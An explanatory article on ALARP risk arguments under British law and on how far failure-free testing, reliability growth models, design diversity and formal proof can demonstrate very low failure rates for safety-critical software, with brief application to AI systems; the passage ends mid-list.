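# ALARP arguments when testing cannot rule out a hazard: safety-critical software and AI models

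## What must an ALARP argument show?

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is British law's standard for risks to people from work. Whoever creates such a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle applies to factories, railways, oil platforms and nuclear power stations, and companies in these industries must be able to argue that they have met it. The argument usually requires an estimate of the size of the risk. Years of breakdown records can provide one for a crane or a pump, but complex software often has no such records. Developers of AI models have had similar difficulty showing that a model cannot do something dangerous.

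A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of water on a staircase, which somebody could slip on. A *risk* is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how severe the harm would be, so a statement of risk must give both. For example, a worker in Great Britain has a chance of less than one in 100,000 of dying in an accident at work in a given year.

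In the more dangerous industries, the operator sets out its reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It normally includes the ALARP argument. A safety case should help the people who run the plant, but the UK government complained in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that nuclear safety cases had become excessively detailed and served mainly to satisfy regulators.

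### The duty and the word "grossly"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as interchangeable, except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory phrase. The Act sets out what employers must achieve and, as HSE explains, lets them decide how. It doesn't define "reasonably practicable", so HSE relies on an earlier court judgment for the meaning.

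In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim that followed a miner's death in an underground roadway, Lord Justice Asquith interpreted "reasonably practicable" as requiring the mine owner to weigh "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner meets the duty by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to leave the risk alone. ALARP demands more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a company must adopt a safety measure even when its cost exceeds its benefit, unless the excess is gross.

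HSE considers it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but plainly not to spend the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The courts have never listed the factors that make a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE declines to offer an algorithm for the cases in between. Some of its divisions use rules of thumb that go back to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under these, costs may be up to about three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the multiple is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

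Usually nobody does this calculation. An inspector compares what the company has done with "relevant good practice", the standards that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law, and a match normally settles the question. Weighing from first principles is mainly needed where good practice is missing or doesn't fit, and HSE gives new technology as an example. Even then, a cost-benefit analysis can't be the whole argument, and a company can't use one to justify doing less than an established standard requires.

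Lawyers still dispute the word "grossly". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a magazine for safety professionals, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), one justice called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which the justice read as requiring only that an employer do all that is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cited the remark when a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed to drop "grossly" and require whatever is proportionate to the level of risk. (Nail's law firm had suggested nearly identical wording to the taskforce.) In March 2026 ministers instead promised to keep the term and define it in legislation for nuclear employers, aiming to finalise the change by the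 end of the year. With or without "grossly", a company must still weigh the risk against the effort and expense of reducing it.

### Three bands of risk

Some risks are too high to be justified by the cost of reducing them. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power people should have to tolerate. HSE responded with a framework called the Tolerability of Risk, and in 2001 extended it to every industry. It divides risks into three regions. In the *unacceptable* region, society won't accept the risk, however expensive it would be to reduce. In the *tolerable* region, people may run the risk for the benefits of the activity, provided the risk has been reduced to ALARP. In the *broadly acceptable* region, the legal duty still applies, but regulators don't press for further reductions.

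A complete argument must therefore show both that the risk is tolerable and that it is ALARP. The 61508 Association, a British industry body named after the main international standard for electronic safety systems, advises in its *ALARP Framework* (2019) that a company should show the risk is tolerable before it begins the final ALARP justification.

The bands need numbers to be usable, and those numbers have been disputed. For a member of the public, HSE puts the broadly acceptable level at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converted this to a radiation dose by assuming that each sievert, the unit of dose, adds 5% to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. One in a million divided by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce objected in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that this is less than a hundredth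 of what an average person in Britain receives, mostly from natural background and medical scans. It also complained more broadly that ALARP had become a ratchet, with regulators and companies attending to "as low as" and forgetting "reasonably practicable".

The government agreed about the dose figure and asked an expert panel to define the bands for nuclear use by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a think tank had found some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late. The framework looks secure because HSE, though revising its guidance to inspectors, does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

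### The test as an inequality

Suppose that a risk falls in the tolerable band. What exactly does the claim "this is ALARP" assert? Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), gave a semi-formal answer. Take the set of designs and ways of operating that the engineers could have chosen, each with a cost and a level of risk. The chosen design is ALARP if no alternative offers lower risk at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Write C for cost, R for risk in money terms, and k for the disproportion factor. Then design A is ALARP if, for every alternative B with a lower risk,

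C(B) − C(A) ≥ k × [R(A) − R(B)]

In words, the extra cost of each safer option is at least k times the safety it adds. An option that is both safer and cheaper makes the left side negative, so the inequality fails and A is not ALARP. Menon and colleagues write the same condition as a ratio, with a negative constant because they subtract the costs in the opposite order. Treating k as fixed is a simplification, since HSE lets it grow with the size of the risk.

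In an invented example, a factory has a hoist with one brake. The manufacturer has sold 500 of these hoists, and over 20 years (10,000 hoist-years) the brake has failed ten times, or once per thousand hoist-years. Suppose that one failure in ten kills the operator, so that the hoist causes 0.0001 deaths a year, and that the company values preventing a death at £2 million. A backup brake that catches nine failures in ten would save 0.00009 deaths a year, worth £180, or £3,600 over the hoist's remaining 20 years without discounting. With a factor of three for workers, the company can refuse the backup brake only if it costs £10,800 or more. It must therefore fit a £5,000 brake, even though the cost exceeds the benefit, but it can refuse a £30,000 one.

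Ten failures is a small sample, and the true rate might be half or double the estimate. HSE expects companies to check whether such uncertainty matters through sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain inputs. Halving the rate lowers the threshold to £5,400, and doubling it raises the threshold to £21,600. Both verdicts stay the same in either case, so the service record is good enough to decide the matter.

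Even with good data, the inequality is hard to apply. "Every alternative" can only mean every alternative that somebody thought of, and the 61508 Association reasonably asks what a company should do if it can't think of one. Menon and colleagues assume that the list of candidates contains an ALARP design. They also insist that R is the risk of the whole system. In real safety cases from several industries, they kept finding the argument that a system is ALARP because each of its hazards is. That doesn't follow, because a measure against one hazard, such as fire on a submarine, may raise the risk from another, such as drowning. The same argument can also excuse spending too little. Tools that check program code for errors without running it may cost too much to justify for one system but be worth buying for several.

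### What goes missing with software

The hoist example depends on how brakes fail. Pads wear and springs crack. Engineers call this *random hardware failure*, in which a part degrades physically and fails at an unpredictable time. Across many copies, though, failures occur at a fairly steady rate, so ten failures in the past 10,000 hoist-years are decent evidence about the next 10,000.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Hardware can fail this way too, for example if a designer specifies the wrong grade of bolt, but all software failures are systematic because code doesn't wear out. A program that divides by zero when two sensors give identical readings will do so every time they agree, in every installed copy. Replacing a worn brake fixes the problem, but installing a fresh copy of the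 program leaves the mistake in place.

A program's behaviour on any given input is fixed, so its probability of failure depends on which inputs it meets. Engineers describe how often each input occurs in real use with an *operational profile*, a probability distribution over inputs. The program's probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. For example, a shutdown program might fail only if the pressure spikes while a temperature sensor is recalibrating. At a plant where that coincidence accounts for one pressure spike in 2,000, the program fails on one spike in 2,000. At a plant that recalibrates ten times as often, the same program fails on about one in 200. A failure probability for software therefore always applies to a program in a particular use.

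Engineers express it in two ways. An emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers give its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. An engine controller acts all the time, so they give its *failure rate*, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. Either figure can be used in the ALARP comparison. If a plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years and the pfd is one in 1,000, the expected frequency of an unchecked emergency is once in 10,000 years. R is that frequency multiplied by the harm such an emergency would do.

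Suppose the invented hoist has a new computer controller that decides when to apply the main brake. The controller has no service history. The engineers have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and when pressed they say that it might fail dangerously once in a hundred years or once in a million years. The same backup brake, which works without the software, is still available for £5,000. If the controller fails once in a hundred years, the backup is worth £36,000 and the company must fit it at any price below £108,000. If it fails once in a million years, the backup is worth £3.60 and the company may refuse to pay even £11. Sensitivity analysis supported a verdict on the mechanical brake, but here it shows only that the evidence can't support one.

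Menon and colleagues admit that their formulation treats risks as known quantities, which in practice they are not. A company might enter its worst-case estimate or its expected value, and Menon and colleagues found no consensus on which to use. If the hoist's owner used the worst case, they would have to spend up to £108,000 on a risk that may be tiny. The expected value depends on how likely the engineers think each failure rate is, and so far they have only a hunch. The owner might do better to spend some of the money on narrowing the range of possible failure rates, an idea known as ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"). The obvious way is to run the controller on realistic inputs and count the failures, but safety-critical systems often have to meet failure rates too low for any affordable amount of testing to confirm.

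## How low a failure rate can failure-free testing demonstrate?

Suppose the hoist company runs its new controller through thousands of simulated lifts and finds no mistakes with the brake. *Failure-free testing* means running a system on inputs that mimic real use and, if it never fails, inferring an upper limit on its failure probability. A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to support any given limit.

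### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the program's probability of failure on demand. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent of one another, it passes n in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

A program that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, a 37% chance of passing 1,000 and a 1% chance of passing 4,600. An engineer who sees 4,600 passes and no failures can therefore be fairly sure that the program fails less often than that, since a less reliable one would be even less likely to pass them all.

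If α is the largest acceptable chance of passing a program that misses the target, the company needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is no more than α. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about −ln α / p. Since −ln α is 3.0 for α = 5% and 4.6 for α = 1%, the company needs about 3/p failure-free tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

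| Target pfd | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. It also notes that engineers ran a test on this scale on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor.

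The 99% means that a program that misses the target has at most a 1% chance of passing the test, not that a program that passes has a 99% chance of meeting the target. Programs that meet the target can also fail the test. One that only just meets it has the same 1% chance of passing, and one with a failure rate ten times lower still fails more than a third of the time. Allowing for a single failure raises the number of tests required from 4.6/p to about 6.6/p.

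For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to the failure rate per hour, λ. The chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so the system must run for about 3/λ hours without failing for 95% confidence and about 4.6/λ for 99%. Bishop (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Martyn Thomas's example that showing a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence takes about 200 days. Several copies of the system can share the hours.

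The hoist controller needs far more than 200 days of failure-free testing. At the earlier prices, the company may refuse the £5,000 backup brake only if the controller fails dangerously less than once in about 2,160 years. Showing that with 99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure. The company's 500 hoists took 20 years to accumulate that much operating time with the old brake.

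### Ten billion hours

Civil airliners face a much stricter target, most often quoted as fewer than 10^-9 (one in a billion) catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this target as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure from one system, and each aircraft probably has many critical systems.

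NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test for a target of this kind, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. That target implies an average of about 10^10 (ten billion) hours between failures. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten copies would need 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

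These are average waits for one failure, and one failure is very weak evidence. Failure-free testing would have to last 4.6 times as long to give 99% confidence, so the 10,000 copies would have to run for more than 500 years.

### Cheaper tests

The target is a probability per mission, so the number of tests needed depends on how often the program has to act during a mission. A flight-control computer that reads its sensors about ten times a second takes 360,000 readings in a ten-hour mission, and can fail on only about three readings in 10^15. A system that acts once a month averages 0.014 demands in ten hours, so it can meet the same target while failing on about one demand in 14 million.

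Butler and Finelli tabulated the expected test time for different demand rates, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system must act | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli accept that testing is practical for a slow system with very quick tests, as in the last row. But they think a tenth of a second per test is optimistic, because a system that acts rarely usually does more work each time. If each test simulated a pipe break that takes ten minutes to play out, the 16 days would become about 260 years on one rig. Somebody also has to decide whether each response was right, which can take longer than producing it. And engineers can't choose the demand rate. An aircraft, for example, needs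 its flight controls many times a second.

The hoist is a favourable case. If each hoist makes 200 lifts a day, 10,000 hoist-years is 730 million lifts, and a simulator running 100 lifts a second would finish in twelve weeks. The company could then make an ALARP argument for refusing the backup brake, if it trusted the simulator.

Testers can also use fewer runs if they analyze the program's code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random tests with a solver, a tool that proves facts about the paths a program can take. One example is a small safety monitor that takes a number as input, usually a low one. The solver proves that the monitor behaves the same way for every input below 50, which covers 99.4% of real use. It can't prove this for the remaining inputs, so the method runs tests only there, and each of them is worth about 176 ordinary ones. In experiments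 on programs whose failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. Cutting Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours a hundredfold would still leave about 11,000 years of testing on one copy.

### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to those gaps to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Because the model uses the whole history of testing, it seems able to support a stronger reliability claim than failure-free testing of the final version alone.

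Butler and Finelli checked the promise against data from an earlier experiment. One program in that experiment failed on 11% of its inputs after two bugs were removed, and on fewer than 0.08% after six were removed. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure probability by about three quarters. They extended the curve to the flight-control target of about three failures in 10^15 inputs, which it reached after 23 repairs.

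But although the model spares developers the long failure-free run at the end, they can't repair a bug until it appears, and on this curve the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, the wait for that bug alone would be 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a curve fitted to six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

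Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at much lower levels of reliability, in data from testing a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 seconds, and the model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. The estimate had grown less than fourfold after nearly twelve times as much testing.

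This is probably because some faults are triggered by many more inputs than others. Those faults appear early, and fixing them helps a lot. Later faults are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, found that about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Growth models have another weakness, which matters even for modest targets. A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, but most models treat repairs as perfect or average out the setbacks. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends the more conservative rule of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. This discards the earlier history, so the zero-failure bound applies again.

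### What a clean record is worth on its own

A confidence level gives the chance that a bad program would pass, but someone deciding whether to switch on a plant would rather know how likely this particular program is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as the strength of an observer's belief and updates it with evidence.

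They began with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives each value of λ a weight of t₀·e^(−λt₀), so high rates become very unlikely. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the weights gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

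When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, because observers usually know something about who wrote the program and how. They therefore calculated what an observer must believe beforehand to give the program an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 failure-free hours. In their most favourable worked example, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test, so the test raised that chance by only four percentage points.

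The result depends on the choice of starting beliefs, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. The gap between feasible testing and a target of 10^-9 is many times larger than a factor of ten. The hoist engineers, who disagreed about whether their controller would fail once in a hundred years or once in a million years, would learn almost nothing from 1,000 hours of testing.

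### The conditions behind the numbers

All these figures depend on the tests being a fair sample of real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which discusses the same ideas for chatbots, sets out the conditions. Testers must sample demands from the operational profile, keep the configuration fixed and reset the system between demands. They also need an *oracle*, a means of telling whether each output is right.

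A failure-free record under one operational profile may be little evidence of reliability under another. The shutdown program described earlier fails on one pressure spike in 2,000 at one plant and on one in 200 at another. Suppose engineers test it with 1,000 spikes typical of the first plant. It has a 61% chance of passing them all, which would support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one failure in about 330 demands. That claim would be false at the second plant. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

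*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers a partial remedy for AI systems. Testers sort their test cases into classes, estimate how often each class occurs in real use, and re-weight the results to match. This can correct for an unrepresentative mix of tests, but not for situations that nobody thought to test.

Keeping the program unchanged is hard in practice. Any modification starts the count again unless the developer can argue that it doesn't affect the earlier results. Moving the program to different hardware raises the same problem.

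Independence between tests is harder to check. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how much a little doubt about independence would change such assessments. In its model, each test result can influence the next, so that successes and failures come in clusters. In the most extreme case, every later result is the same as the first. A program that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many the testers run.

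Salako and Zhao imagined a nuclear protection system with a target failure rate of one in 10,000 and an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance of clustering of this general kind. They calculated the lowest confidence in meeting the target that was consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, that confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

This happens because an imperfect program should eventually fail if the tests are any good. Even one that fails only once in 100,000 demands has practically no chance of passing ten million independent tests, so an assessor who sees ten million passes should begin to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a related case, in which a record with no failures can support less confidence than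 a record with some. The collapse in confidence depends on the assessor being certain that the program has a fault. Preliminary results from Salako and Zhao suggest that doubts about independence reduce confidence much less if the assessor allows that the program may have none.

The oracle became a larger worry as computers got faster. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject of their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with fixed limits, often a pfd of 10^-4 or 10^-5, below which testing could show nothing. What testing can show depends on the system, the confidence wanted and the money available, and cheap computing had made it feasible to run very large numbers of tests on emulators. The doubt is then whether the test rig and the oracle are completely trustworthy.

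This doubt limits how confident the engineers can be, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hoist engineers think it equally likely that their controller meets its target or misses it, and see a 10% chance that the simulator can't reveal the controller's failures. However many failure-free lifts they simulate, the probability that the controller meets the target can't rise above about 91%, because a bad controller would also produce a perfect record on such a simulator. After the first few million lifts, they would do better to spend their money on checking the simulator.

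How testers record failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene when the planned movement looks unsafe. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded the four failures without their types, an assessor would have to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who tried to use such records cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

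Targets have become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B needed a pfd of 10^-7, according to the 2011 article, and the one for a proposed newer reactor, the UK EPR, needed 10^-9. By the zero-failure bound, this raises the number of failure-free tests required from 46 million to 4.6 billion.

### Can software have a failure rate at all?

Some engineers reject this approach. Tudor (2020) argued in *What do we know about software reliability?*, on the safety engineers' mailing list, that software doesn't wear out, so its reliability is "somewhat meaningless". Butler and Finelli had partly agreed in 1993, writing that a program is either correct or incorrect. But they added that its failures are still unpredictable because its inputs are. Littlewood gives the same answer.

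Tudor later developed the objection with Daniels in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). They accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but dispute that the probability of success is the same on every run. The formula (1 − p)^n applies only to a series of independent trials with a constant probability of success, which statisticians call a *Bernoulli process*.

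Daniels and Tudor offer several counterexamples. One is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it were switched on in March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours and then fail on the next leap day. They say that in both cases engineers would have been highly confident that the program was correct.

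Within months, Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor had never defined a trial. If engineers clear the memory before each run, the counter always starts at zero and the trials are independent. If they don't, the trials are not a Bernoulli process and the formula should not be used. Ladkin's model case is a reactor shutdown device that resets itself completely after every command. The reset has to happen in service as well as on the test rig, or the tested system will differ from the one in the plant.

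Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-year example a textbook mistake. If the date affects the program, testers must sample from all the dates on which people will use it.

Strictly, neither example breaks the bound. The 65,535 clean runs support a claim, at 99% confidence, of fewer than one failure in about 14,000 runs, and the program fails once in 65,536. The leap-year program's clean record supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 7,600 hours, and the day it fails comes once in about 35,000 hours. The tests never supported the claim that either program was correct. But Daniels and Tudor have a point about risk. Every copy of the leap-year program fails on the same day, which could be far worse than the same number of failures scattered over four years, and an average rate doesn't distinguish the two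 cases.

Their more practical objection is that engineers may not know what their program depends on. Ladkin gives good evidence for this from a trial in the North Sea, where experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signal around a ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar didn't use the signal, but one small component took its timing from it. Testers who had left satellite signals out of the operational profile would have got a misleading result, however many tests they ran. Ladkin concludes that developers must find out exactly what their system takes as input.

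Daniels and Tudor also object to treating a million copies run for an hour each as equivalent to one copy run for a million hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference if each run is a proper trial. The objection is stronger for software that runs continuously, because a program that slowly fills its memory and crashes after 100 hours would pass a million one-hour tests. Butler and Finelli's calculation for 10,000 copies is less open to this objection, since each copy would still run for 114 years.

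The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Daniels and Tudor concede that the mathematics may suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of past events. Ladkin agrees that engineers can't just look up a number of tests in the table in IEC 61508, the main international standard. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already called the guidance around that table sparse and sometimes misleading. Both sides also accept that no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour before an aircraft enters service.

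They differ over modest targets. The software at Sizewell B needed a pfd of only 10^-3 because a separate hard-wired system backed it up, and Littlewood and Strigini report that testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a reactor protection system with the same target. The regulator assessed that system on qualitative arguments before the utility volunteered a statistical demonstration. Reactor shutdown suits statistical testing well because demands are rare, the system can start afresh each time, and engineers have studied the operating conditions for decades. Littlewood and Strigini worry that a blanket rejection of statistics would lead developers to skip such tests even where they are feasible, and to ask for trust because they followed good practice.

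## Can proof, redundancy or past experience make up the difference?

Failure-free testing can show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands or, with more effort, less than once in 10,000. Engineers who need a stronger claim have to add other evidence. They may point out that their development method has always worked, install a second system in case the main one fails, or prove mathematically that the program is correct.

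### A method that has always worked

Suppose a supplier has used the same method on n earlier products, and all of them met their reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about that chance, and then sees n successes in n trials, should give the next product a probability of success of

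(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With eight successes the probability is 9/10. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes, and 99.9% takes 998.

If the supplier of the invented hoist controller has those eight successes, there is still a 10% chance that the controller misses its target. If a controller that misses the target fails dangerously once in 100 years, and one that meets it never does, the expected rate is one dangerous failure in 1,000 years. At the earlier prices, the company could justify leaving out a backup brake only if the brake cost £10,800 or more, so it must still fit the £5,000 one.

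Even this estimate is probably generous. It assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance between programs. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building an electronic flight-control system. The estimate also assumes that the earlier products met their targets. For a target of 10^-9 per hour, nobody would know that until the products had been in service for a very long time. An observer with great faith in the method can start from a higher probability, but then the supplier's record adds little. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini don't expect the gain to be dramatic.

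### Several versions of one program

Engineers guard against hardware breakdowns by fitting spares. Spare copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so some engineers use *design diversity*, in which separate teams write different versions from one specification. In its best-known form, N-version programming, all the versions run at once and the system uses the majority result. If versions failed independently, two versions with a pfd of 10^-3 would fail together on one demand in a million.

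In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

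Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 got more than 99.9% of the inputs right. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer left out one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' geometry and numerical analysis and thought the specification was sound. Students at both universities made the same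 mistakes, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

This can happen without carelessness, because some inputs are harder than others and a failure by one version is a sign that the input is hard. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each version then has a pfd of 10^-3. On a hard demand both fail with probability 1/100, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than independence would predict. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula, in which the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two pfds plus a covariance that measures how far the inputs that are hard for one version are also hard for the other. In the example the product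 is 10^-6 and the covariance is 99 times larger.

The pair is still ten times more reliable than either version alone, so diversity is worth having. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 versions in three programming languages that passed the 200 tests. More than one version failed on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many versions made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Mixing languages and AI systems did not eliminate the shared failures, but majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting was best at suppressing a single bad version, as the worst version failed 10,469 times and the worst trio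 419 times.

A safety case needs a figure for the specific system, and an average over thousands of trios of versions doesn't provide one. To find out how often two particular versions fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would test a single system with the same target. Evidence from earlier pairs has the same problem as a supplier's record.

### Proving the program correct

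Engineers can write the specification in mathematical language and formally prove that the program satisfies it. The proof covers every input, so it doesn't depend on an operational profile or a sample of tests.

The proof may contain a mistake, made by a person or by the software that produced it. A faulty proof is not evidence about the program's quality, and the program might be nearly perfect or very bad. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem, and by 2012 Littlewood and Rushby were counting mechanically checked proofs among the strongest evidence available for a simple program.

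Better proof tools can't help if the specification doesn't match the world. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. Both had known faults, and the selected one could not send its commands. A separate unit also monitored the fuel, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health, which had shaped the requirements for several components. Proving that the software met those requirements would only have shown that it followed the flawed rule.

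### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use proof in a numerical argument without treating it as certain. They call a program *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody would believe this of a large program, but an assessor who has seen a formal specification, a checked proof and a clean test record for a very simple one might be 99% sure that it is perfect, which makes its *probability of imperfection* 1%.

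They apply this to a system with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and engineers have tested it enough to claim a pfd of p_A. Channel B is simple, and has a probability p_B of being imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

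P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

With p_A = 10^-3 and p_B = 10^-2, the bound is 10^-5.

Multiplying is valid here, though it was not for two versions with known pfds. When A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, which makes another fallible program more likely to fail too. But perfection is a property of B as a whole, so whether B has a dangerous fault doesn't depend on how hard the current demand is. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, extends the argument to systems that run continuously, using A's failure rate in place of its pfd.

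The bound comes with several conditions:

- The two channels must share as little machinery as possible, such as sensors or a component that chooses between them.
- Engineers must have tested A on realistic demands, with a reliable means of spotting failures.
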